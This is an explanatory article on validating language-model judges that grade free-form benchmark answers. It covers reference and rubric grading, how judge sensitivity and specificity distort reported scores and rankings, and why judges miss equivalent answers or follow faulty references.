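# Validating language-model judges on static benchmarks, and how benchmarks saturate

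## How a language model grades a fixed benchmark

Researchers compare AI systems by giving each of them the same test and counting the right answers. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers reuse unchanged, often for years, so that new systems face the same questions as earlier ones. Each question usually comes with a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct. When every answer was a letter from A to D, a few lines of code could do the grading. Many newer benchmarks require free-form answers, which are often graded by another language model, called a judge. The judge compares the system's answer with the reference answer and returns a verdict.

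A judge can mark a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance) or a correct answer wrong (a false rejection). Both kinds of error affect the published score, which is the share of answers the judge marked correct. That score may differ from the system's true accuracy, the share that competent human graders would find correct. Measuring the difference requires human labels, which are grades people give to the same answers, but many researchers never collect them. These errors matter more as systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. At that point, one or two points of grading error can be as large as the gaps on the leaderboard.

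### One question from prompt to score

Humanity's Last Exam illustrates the procedure. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in 2025 and fixed the set at 2,500 questions that April. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions. About 24 percent are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The organisers banned open-ended questions so that grading could be automatic.

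One of the questions is about hummingbirds. It describes a small oval bone embedded in the tendon of a tail muscle, and the task is to give the number of paired tendons that the bone supports. The system under test receives this text along with instructions to explain its reasoning, state a final answer and attach a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose it produces three paragraphs of anatomy ending in "four paired tendons", and suppose the reference answer is "4". (Both are invented here.)

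A program then puts the question, the whole response and the reference answer into a prompt for the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prints this prompt in full. The judge has to fill in four fields: the final answer it extracted from the response, an explanation of whether that answer matches the reference, a yes or no, and the system's stated confidence. The prompt allows a small margin of error on numerical answers and instructs the judge not to attempt the problem itself. The judge only has to recognize that "four paired tendons" and "4" are the same answer, which is much easier than answering the exam question, so a model that would fail the exam might still grade it well.

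Finally, the program counts the yes verdicts. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.12 percent, which works out to 1,153 yeses out of 2,500.

Other benchmarks follow the same outline but differ in details, some of which affect the score. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the foundations of early reading and writing, removes the system's chain of thought before the judge receives the answer, so that a long reasoning trace cannot obscure a one-word reply. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), built from Korean college-entrance mathematics, passes the full response to the judge but withholds the name of the system that wrote it. If neither the parsing code nor a fallback judge can read a multiple-choice answer, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* drops it from the total rather than counting it as wrong, which favors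 systems with messy output.

Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt could change the grades on edge cases, such as whether a numerical answer is precise enough, and encourages anyone who reports a score to document both. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) go further in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* and recommend treating a benchmark as a triplet of dataset, model and judge.

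### Why not a program, or a person?

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* needs only six text patterns to find the chosen letter in most responses. But with five options, random guessing gets a fifth of the questions right on average. Park and colleagues therefore rewrote their exam items as short-answer questions.

Exact match keeps the free-form question and has a program compare the final answer with the reference, character by character. This is fast and perfectly repeatable. It is also brittle, since "35" and "the answer is 35" are different strings, as are "1/2" and "0.5". One can write rules for each such case, but the supply of cases is endless, and in advanced mathematics the rules give out altogether. Ballon and colleagues describe an olympiad problem whose reference answer is the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5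 gave the closed form ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, that is, n(n+1)/3 rounded up. The two are equal, but it took two expert mathematicians, with a group of language models helping, to confirm it. No string comparison would have got there. (Of the two judges that graded this answer, one accepted it and the other rejected it.)

A better way to grade computer code is to run it and see whether it passes its tests. This doesn't work for answers that a machine can't execute, such as a count of hummingbird tendons.

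People could grade all of these answers, and their grades are the standard for checking a judge, but they are too expensive to use for routine grading. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard lists 55 entries. At 2,500 questions each, that is up to 137,500 answers, and each new system adds another 2,500. Many of the answers are in fields where the grader would need a graduate degree.

So judges took over free-form grading because they tolerate differences in wording and cost less than human graders. But they need not do all of the grading. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a set of physics questions about videos, a panel of judges extracts the number from the system's free-text answer, and ordinary code then checks whether it is within 0.5 of the reference. This seems a sensible default for numerical answers, because the judge handles only the step that code does badly.

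### References, rubrics and pairs

The procedure described so far, grading against a reference, suits questions with one short right answer. The match need not be literal. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), for instance, a numerical answer passes if it falls within the range or tolerance stored with the question, but a multiple-choice answer must contain exactly the right letters, with no partial credit.

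A judge that follows its instructions to grade against a reference answer will reject a correct answer whenever the reference is wrong, and nothing in its output will reveal the error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The reviewers also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, assumes a limit of ten million cycles, though one million is an equally standard choice. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports a milder version of this problem in its own answer lists, discovered after many systems kept giving a valid synonym that the list lacked.

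For tasks with no short right answer, such as essay questions or professional advice, experts write a rubric that lists what a good response should contain. The judge marks each item present or absent, and the score is the sum of the items present, sometimes weighted. *PRBench* (2025) uses expert-written rubrics for high-stakes professional reasoning, and *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses them for open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. A rubric allows partial credit and breaks one large judgement into several small ones. It therefore requires more verdicts. In a validation sample for *BLUEX v2*, grading five systems' answers to eleven subquestions took 200 separate yes-or-no decisions.

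The third method uses no stored answer. The judge receives two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a system's result is its win rate, the share of comparisons it won. This suits questions of taste or helpfulness, where people find it easier to rank two answers than to score one. But a win rate depends on the opponent, so a system can win 80 percent of its comparisons because it is good or because its rival is poor. It also doesn't measure the share of a system's answers that are true. Accuracy, and how close a system is to a test's ceiling, are better measured with references and rubrics.

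### The margin of error beside a score

Leaderboards often print a score with a margin, as in 46.12 ± 1.95. The margin comes from the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically move if the developers had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. The derivation is short. Count each verdict as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If a share s of the verdicts are 1, the variance of a single verdict is s(1 − s). Averaging n independent verdicts divides that variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score:

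$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For Sonnet 5.5, s is 0.4612 and n is 2,500, so the standard error is 0.00997. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of ±1.95 percentage points, the figure Scale Labs reports. The formula also reproduces the margin in GPT-5's score of 25.3 ± 1.7, reported in the *Nature* article on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

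Scale Labs uses these intervals to rank systems, placing one above another only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the other's. The five systems with scores from 44.32 to 46.50 percent therefore tie for second place.

The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of questions and assumes that every grade is right. If the judge marked 50 correct answers wrong among 2,500 verdicts, the score would fall by two points, slightly more than the printed margin, and the margin would hardly change. Adding questions does not correct a systematic error, because the judge repeats it on the new questions while the interval narrows around the wrong score. How far the score moves depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it marks correct) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks wrong).

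### How often anyone checks

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) provide the best available count of how often researchers test their judges against people. They collected 14,171 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four language-processing conferences and used language models to extract how each paper had evaluated its results. They analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-generation tasks. The share of these papers that used a judge rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent from 2020 to 2025, but judges did not simply replace it, since papers with a judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation.

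In the survey, 16 percent of all 2025 papers compared a language-model judge with people. Since 46 percent of that year's papers used a judge, about 35 percent of those that used one made this comparison.

The second figure, "fewer than 8%", is 254 papers out of all 3,334. That total includes three years when almost nobody used a judge, so the percentage understates how often papers that used a judge reported checking it. Of the 679 papers that used one, 254 (37.4 percent) reported a check and more than six in ten did not.

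Of the 425 papers without a check, 246 had no human evaluation. The other 179 had grades from both people and a judge but did not report a comparison. In about three quarters of those 179, the people and the judge had assessed at least one quality in common, so the researchers already had much of what a check requires.

These counts are approximate. On a sample of 90 papers, the extraction agreed with human readers 88.9 percent of the time about whether a paper included a validation, and the human readers agreed with each other only 75.6 percent of the time. The survey also looked for a comparison within each paper, so it would count researchers who relied on someone else's earlier validation of the same judge as not having checked.

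The survey's choice of tasks is a larger limitation. Yang and colleagues left out 15 common tasks, including code generation, mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions, mostly because the output can be checked by running it or comparing it with a stored answer. Dialogue, translation and summarisation dominate the remaining tasks, and question answering accounts for about 14 percent. The exclusion makes sense for a survey of text quality, but it leaves out much of what Humanity's Last Exam covers. Yang and colleagues also assume that mathematical answers can be checked exactly, but in practice a judge often checks them, as in Park and colleagues' work. Park and colleagues did test their judge, but against a deterministic automatic check rather than against people. The survey doesn't show how many other developers of short-answer benchmarks run any such test, and the rate could be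 higher or lower than 37 percent.

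## How judge errors change a reported score

When people and a judge each mark the same answers correct or wrong, every answer falls into one of four groups. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Korean statutes, includes a count of this kind. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the answers. Two of the researchers then graded the same answers with access to the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The table shows each group as a percentage of all answers.

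| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 (false acceptances) |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8 (false rejections) | 27.1 |

Human graders marked 72.0 percent of the answers correct, and the judge marked 62.1 percent correct. For example, the judge rejected answers that were factually consistent but short on detail, which a human grader would have accepted. The judge still agreed with the human graders on 88.3 percent of the answers. Both kinds of error reduce agreement, but false acceptances raise the score while false rejections lower it. The judge falsely accepted 0.9 percent of the answers and falsely rejected 10.8 percent, so its score was 9.9 points below the human graders' score.

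Some judges' errors change the score far less. *KCSAT-ML* compared a judge with rule-based grading on 70,431 responses to Korean mathematics questions and found the judge too lenient on 0.50 percent and too strict on 0.19 percent, which raises the score by about a third of a percentage point. The grading was easy because the judge had the reference answer and the answers were integers.

The counts in such a table depend on the system as well as the judge, because a stronger system gives the judge fewer wrong answers to accept and more correct ones to reject. Sensitivity (q₁), the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity (q₀), the share of wrong answers it rejects, do not depend on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Here the judge accepted 61.2 of the 72.0 percent of answers that were correct, so its sensitivity was 0.85, and rejected 27.1 of the 28.0 percent that were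 wrong, so its specificity was 0.97.

### From true accuracy to reported score

Let θ be a system's true accuracy. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers, which contributes q₁θ to the score. It also accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong answers, which contributes (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). The expected reported score p is the sum:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

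$$p = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_0+q_1-1)$$

This is linear in θ, so anyone who knows q₀ and q₁ can invert it to recover the true accuracy, though estimating those rates requires human labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The expected reported score is then p = 0.6θ + 0.3, where θ is the true accuracy of the model being judged.

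| True accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, so a system that gets everything wrong scores 30 percent and a perfect system scores 90 percent. The reported score is too high when a system's true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. At 75 percent the errors cancel, because out of 100 answers the judge accepts 7.5 of the 25 wrong ones and rejects 7.5 of the 75 correct ones.

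For any imperfect judge, the crossover is at (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁). For the judge in *Beyond Case Law* it is about 18 percent, so if that judge's error rates held for other systems, it would underrate nearly all the useful ones. By contrast, in *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, 60 to 65 percent of the errors made by the best three were false acceptances. One therefore can't assume that judges are generally strict or generally lenient and adjust scores by instinct.

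The gap between two systems' reported scores is the true gap multiplied by the slope of the line, q₀ + q₁ − 1. With a slope of 0.6, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6, but the sampling noise doesn't shrink with it. Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 80 and 70 percent, and each answers its own random sample of questions. Their reported scores are 78 and 72, and establishing the difference takes about 2.8 times as many questions as it would with a perfect grader. This factor is roughly one over the slope squared. Near the ceiling, where true gaps are already small, the reported gap can be too small to detect.

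Slopes can be much lower than 0.6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, so the true accuracies were known. Two small systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked a judge whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The judge had to work out that answer itself, which is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, and the error rates were correspondingly high.

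On the law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, accepted about 85 percent of the correct answers but also about 70 percent of the wrong ones. Gemma's true accuracy was 33.4 percent, but its reported score was 72.3. Qwen's true accuracy was 30.8 percent, and its reported score was 69.8. The reported gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6 only by luck, because the judge's error rates differed between the two systems. If they had been equal, the reported gap would have been about 0.16 times the true gap, or less than half a point.

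### How a ranking reverses

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, and their sum q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1, a higher true accuracy always gives a higher expected score, so the judge's errors don't change the expected order of the systems. But these rates may differ between systems. For example, a judge may recognize correct answers more often when a system states them plainly.

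Suppose a judge has a specificity of 0.9 on two systems. System A is right 80 percent of the time and System B 78 percent. The judge accepts 90 percent of A's correct answers and 97 percent of B's.

$$p_A = 0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.740$$
$$p_B = 0.97 \times 0.78 + 0.10 \times 0.22 = 0.779$$

System B, the weaker one, leads by almost four points at a sensitivity of 0.97. Any sensitivity above about 0.92 would have put it ahead, so a difference of two or three points in sensitivity is enough to reverse a true gap of two points.

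On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6 percent and Qwen's was 71.8. With Mistral Large as judge, they scored 69.9 and 82.6, which turned Gemma's lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 12.7. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the deficit was 11.5 points, and both confidence intervals excluded zero by a wide margin. Both judges accepted about 75 percent of Gemma's correct answers, but 98 or 99 percent of Qwen's. Favoritism toward a related model can't explain this, since Gemma 4 31B underrated a model from its own family.

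Errors are more systematic when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the stored responses of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and to underrate models more accurate than itself. This happens because models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. A judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong.

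Judge errors can reverse the whole ranking of systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for questions with two possible answers, when every system is right wherever the judge is right and on some further questions too. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A system that gets those 80 and 5 more right will agree with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. A better system that gets those 80 and 15 more right shares only 5 mistakes with the judge and scores 85, because each additional correct answer lowers its score by a point.

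Real systems aren't so neatly nested, and most exams have more than two options. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers as the answer key for the ten best models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, the ranking was heavily scrambled but not fully reversed. Giving the judge a trusted reference answer should weaken this mechanism considerably, because the judge no longer has to produce the correct answer itself.

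Judge errors can also change rankings by win rate. Lee and colleagues ranked six models using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous responses. They then ranked the models using judges' choices and compared the rankings over 100 random subsets of the data. GPT-4.1 reproduced the human order in 86 percent of the subsets, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none, though Gemini typically put only one of the fifteen pairs in the wrong order. The judges made these errors even though the closest two models in the human ranking were almost six points apart, and leaderboards often separate systems by less.

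### Why more questions don't help

A longer test reduces the random error from the choice of questions, but not the judge's bias. It gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge marks answers correct, which can differ from the system's accuracy. When the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, grades a system whose true accuracy is 50 percent, the expected score is 60 percent at any test length. With 50 questions, a typical 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent, which includes the true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the interval runs from about 57 to 63 percent and excludes the true accuracy.

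Lee and colleagues simulated how often the usual 95 percent confidence interval, computed from the raw score, contains the true accuracy. They kept the same judge and set the true accuracy to each of 21 values, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five. At each value, they ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 graded answers each. A valid interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95 percent of runs, but the raw-score interval almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 values.

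The exceptions are true accuracies near 75 percent, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel. Coverage falls quickly on either side. By a normal approximation, coverage is about 71 percent when the true accuracy is 70 percent, and 2 percent when the true accuracy is 60 percent.

A better judge distorts the score less than one that wrongly accepts 30 percent of wrong answers. Most developers would be happy with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.98. With that judge, a true accuracy of 80 percent appears as 78.8 percent, and on a test of 2,500 questions the raw 95 percent interval would contain the true accuracy only about 69 percent of the time.

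The same problem affects tests of whether one system is better than another. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. A plausible explanation is that a very consistent judge adds little random scatter, so even a small bias toward one system becomes statistically significant.

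Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, puts a limit on what extra questions can achieve for ratings on a scale. Anand had nine judges rate the responses of dozens of systems from 0 to 5, and split the variance of about 350,000 ratings into its sources. One source is real differences between systems, with variance σₛ². Another, with variance σₛⱼ², is the tendency of particular judges to favor particular systems. If a single judge grades an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the comparison (the share of variation in systems' average scores that reflects differences between the systems) approaches

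$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

This expression doesn't include the number of questions. On prompts from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, the limit was 0.60 with all nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 with the six current ones. By convention, 0.8 is the minimum for a reliable measure. Three of the four question sets passed that minimum with the current judges, so the limit isn't always a practical obstacle. When judges compared two responses side by side instead of rating each alone, the limit rose to 0.986, so high that it hardly mattered. However, a response then won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second.

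Anand's method measures how far judges differ from one another, not how far they differ from people. If all nine judges favor the same system for the same bad reason, the calculation counts their shared preference as a real difference between systems. The true limits could therefore be lower.

### Absolute scores, rankings and trends

How much judge errors matter depends on the conclusion drawn from the benchmark. Absolute claims, such as that a system answers 80 percent of the questions correctly or has passed the human experts' score, are the hardest to support. If the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, or the reverse, the score is wrong even if the judge treats every system alike.

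A ranking can still be correct despite large errors of that kind, provided the judge makes them at the same rates for every system. If the rates differ, the ranking can be wrong, even when the judge's overall agreement with people is high. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true grades on a share r of a system's answers, the score it gives that system can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Two systems' scores could be off in opposite directions, so the order is guaranteed only when the true gap is larger than 2(1 − r). At the 88.3 percent agreement reported in *Beyond Case Law*, the gap would have to be more than 23 points. To guarantee the order of systems two points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99 percent for each of them. This is a worst case and most comparisons will do better, but you can't identify which ones from agreement alone.

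A trend over time has the same weakness, because it compares older systems with newer ones. If the error rates stay constant, the reported trend has the right direction but the wrong size. With a slope of 0.6, a rise in true accuracy from 50 to 80 percent appears as a rise from 60 to 78. But the error rates may change even if the developers never alter the judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each release of a system changes the outputs that the judge has to assess. Suppose a new version has the same 60 percent accuracy as the old one, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the reported score rises from 58 to 62 percent.

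Replacing the judge partway through can similarly change a score while the answers stay fixed (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). The score can fall even when the new judge is better. If the true accuracy is 60 percent and sensitivity stays at 0.9, raising specificity from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the reported score from 66 to 58 percent. A chart would show an eight-point decline unless the developers had also regraded the old answers with the new judge.

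## Why a judge gives the wrong grade

To grade a response against a reference answer, a judge has to find the response's final answer, decide whether it means the same thing as the reference, and decide how much imprecision to allow. It can fail at any of these steps. If the reference is incomplete or missing, the judge also has to work out the right answer itself. Some failures mostly cause false rejections and others mostly cause false acceptances, so whether a score comes out too low or too high depends a good deal on the task.

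### Equivalent answers that look different

*U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) assembles 1,100 problems from university mathematics courses and introduces μ-MATH, a test for judges that grade solutions to such problems. Four models each attempted 271 problems whose answers are hard to grade, producing 1,084 solutions. The judge receives the problem, the reference answer and one solution. Mathematicians had already established the correct verdicts with the help of software that checks formal equivalence.

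One of the problems asks for an integral. The reference answer is

$$\frac{\cot^4(10x)}{42}+\frac{\cot^6(10x)}{63}+C$$

and a model answered

$$\frac{2-3\sin^2(10x)}{126\,\sin^6(10x)}+C$$

Substituting u = 1/sin²(10x), so that cot²(10x) = u − 1, turns the reference into (2u³ − 3u² + 1)/126 + C and the model's answer into (2u³ − 3u²)/126 + C. They differ only by 1/126, which C absorbs. The model's answer is therefore correct, but a judge that compares only how the expressions look will reject it.

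Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a correct derivative because it was written in a different form from the reference. The solution was a sum of three fractions and the reference was a single fraction, and Claude judged them different because the degrees of the polynomials didn't match. Qwen2.5-Math 72B put the three fractions over a common denominator, got the reference answer and accepted the solution.

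The two judges differed in the same way across the whole test. Claude accepted 62.5 percent of the correct solutions and Qwen accepted 80.9 percent, but Qwen also accepted a third of the wrong ones, compared with about a tenth for Claude. After reading many verdicts, Chernyshev and colleagues concluded that conservative judges stay close to the form of the reference answer, while lenient judges follow a solution through long derivations, which lets them confirm difficult equivalences but gives them more chances to approve a wrong answer by mistake.

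The error rates of these 2024 models are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o3-mini, the Humanity's Last Exam judge released in January 2025, did much better, accepting 89.0 percent of the correct solutions and rejecting 90.2 percent of the wrong ones. Its error rates should be lower on ordinary problems, since μ-MATH is a deliberate collection of awkward ones. The split verdict on GPT-5's olympiad sum in Ballon and colleagues' audit of the Omni-MATH benchmark involved the same kind of difficulty.

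### Picking out the wrong answer

A long solution can contain several things that look like final answers. In one U-MATH problem, a particle's position at time t is 2t³ − 3t² − 12t + 8, and part of the task is to find when it speeds up. The worked solution first lists an interval from −1 to 1/2, where velocity and acceleration have the same sign, then shortens it to run from 0 to 1/2 because time can't be negative. A judge that took the first interval as the final answer would reject a correct solution.

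A judge can also be too lenient, as when a response offers "Vienna or Prague" and the judge accepts whichever city matches the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) guards against this by having the judge first record whether the response commits to one answer. A response that lists several candidates gets only about a quarter of a mark.

It is hard to say how common these errors are. μ-MATH scores only the final verdict, so it doesn't separate a badly extracted answer from a missed equivalence. The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam requires the judge to write down the answer it extracted, so anyone can check the extraction.

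A program must also extract the verdict from the judge's output, which sometimes doesn't contain a clear one. With a prompt that set out the grading steps, Llama 3.1 70B gave no clear verdict on 13.8 percent of the μ-MATH solutions, and Chernyshev and colleagues counted these cases as errors. With a simpler prompt the figure was 5.0 percent. For o3-mini it was zero with either prompt.

### Accepting a vague answer

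*Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs human graders to mark "December" wrong if a question asks for a date and the reference is "December 20". They can accept "December 20, in Paris", as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. A judge can easily accept "December" by mistake, because it leaves out the day but doesn't contradict the reference.

Some questions don't make clear how precise an answer must be. In several of their early graders, Feng and colleagues let the judge mark an answer as coarser than the reference or as covering only part of it. When the judge graded the same answers again, these were among the grades it was least likely to repeat. Benchmark developers can avoid some of this trouble by stating the required precision in the question.

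A judge can also give the wrong grade when the correct answer is a list. In U-MATH, a solution passes only if it answers every part in full, so a solution to a problem that asks for a function's saddle points has to give all of them. A judge that stopped at the first match would accept an incomplete list.

### Following an incomplete reference

Suppose a question asks where a river begins and ends, but the reference gives only where it ends. A response that names both places is correct, but the reference supports only half of it. Feng and colleagues found cases like this when they audited 60 answers to 52 general-knowledge questions. The stored reference lists were partly wrong for 11 of the questions, and for 3 more, they couldn't determine whether the lists were acceptable.

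They then measured how such gaps affect a current judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judge saw the reference list and marked each answer correct or incorrect. On the 624 answers they used for development, it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. On a fresh set, which human graders checked by looking up the facts themselves, the judge rejected about 20 percent of the correct answers and accepted about 3 percent of the wrong ones.

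A more capable judge won't help much if it grades only against the list, as instructed. Feng and colleagues gave the judge more evidence. Their grader accepts a match with the reference; otherwise, it uses a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The program that compiles the note is given only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. On the fresh set, this method cut the average credit lost on correct answers from 20 to 8 percent, but raised the average credit given to wrong answers from 3 to 7 percent.

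The judge given extra evidence also cost about four times as much per answer. The plain judge was more accurate on answers marked correct in the benchmark's own labels, which follow the references. The extra evidence therefore seems worth paying for mainly when the references are old or lack detail.

### Grading with no reference

One question in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, asks for the area of a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). One response states the correct formula and substitutes the coordinates, but writes 3 − 3 instead of −3 − 3. It concludes that the area is 0 and that the three points must therefore lie on a line. The true area is 3. A judge with the true area in its prompt only has to notice that 0 and 3 are different, but a judge without it has to redo the arithmetic, because everything else in the response looks right.

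This response was MT-Bench's own reference answer, written by GPT-4. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers to 40 of the benchmark's mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent.

Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in experiments covering three languages. They first tested how much the judges knew about the task they were grading, then added a reference answer to the prompt and varied its position. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, though most settings may have changed far less. Where Kranti and Vajjala had human labels, the changes generally brought the judge closer to them.

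*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings on a scale. Twelve judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top. Its explanation is that most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation. This is plausible, since language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge, using balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 500 test pairs. A judge with no help scored 0.645, where guessing would score 0.5. Relevant background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and the reference answer raised it to 0.919. Part of the last gain arose because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference.

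### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge can be trusted to grade a question without a reference answer if it can't answer the question itself. They corrected the faulty MT-Bench references and worked with finance experts to write another 160 questions, each of which took about an hour to write. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses.

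Three analysts with finance degrees graded each response using the human-written solution, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues discarded the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, which left 1,036.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each had answered every question itself, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

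| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had failed themselves, while the fifth, Yi, did poorly whether or not it had failed the question. A human-written reference removed most of the difference, and GPT-4o's agreement was, if anything, higher on the questions it had failed. The reference also mattered more than the size of the judge. Across all questions, the small Qwen model reached 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references.

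A judge can solve the question first and use its own answer in place of a human reference, but this works poorly on the questions it gets wrong, where it most needs help. In a second task, the judge had to choose the correct response from a pair. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.78 on the questions it had solved and 0.14 on those it had failed. With human references, its kappa on the failed questions rose to 0.80.

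A reference helps the judge if it is correct, and it matters little who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o had solved, agreement was 0.69 when the judge was given human-written references and 0.61 when it was given GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. So a developer can have a model draft the answer key if somebody competent checks it.

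Some of the drop in kappa on failed questions could be an artefact, because kappa depends on the proportion of correct answers, which is probably lower on hard questions. This can't explain the whole drop, because the same questions gave high kappas once the judge had a reference. Agreement between the judge and the analysts could also hide errors, because the analysts worked from the same human-written solutions that the judge later received. A mistake in one of those solutions could have misled both.

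*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) supports this with an earlier experiment, in which models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately when they had the reference answer.

Mathematical ability still matters when a judge has a reference answer, because confirming that two answers are equivalent can take several steps of algebra. In μ-MATH, which gives every judge the reference, solving and judging are related but distinct skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41 percent of U-MATH's text problems and Qwen2.5-Math 72B solved 69 percent, yet they were about equally good judges overall. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both solved more than 90 percent, but R1 accepted only 77 percent of the correct solutions, 12 percentage points fewer than o3-mini. Chernyshev and colleagues read R1's reasoning and found that it often gave too much weight to minor details of the reference.

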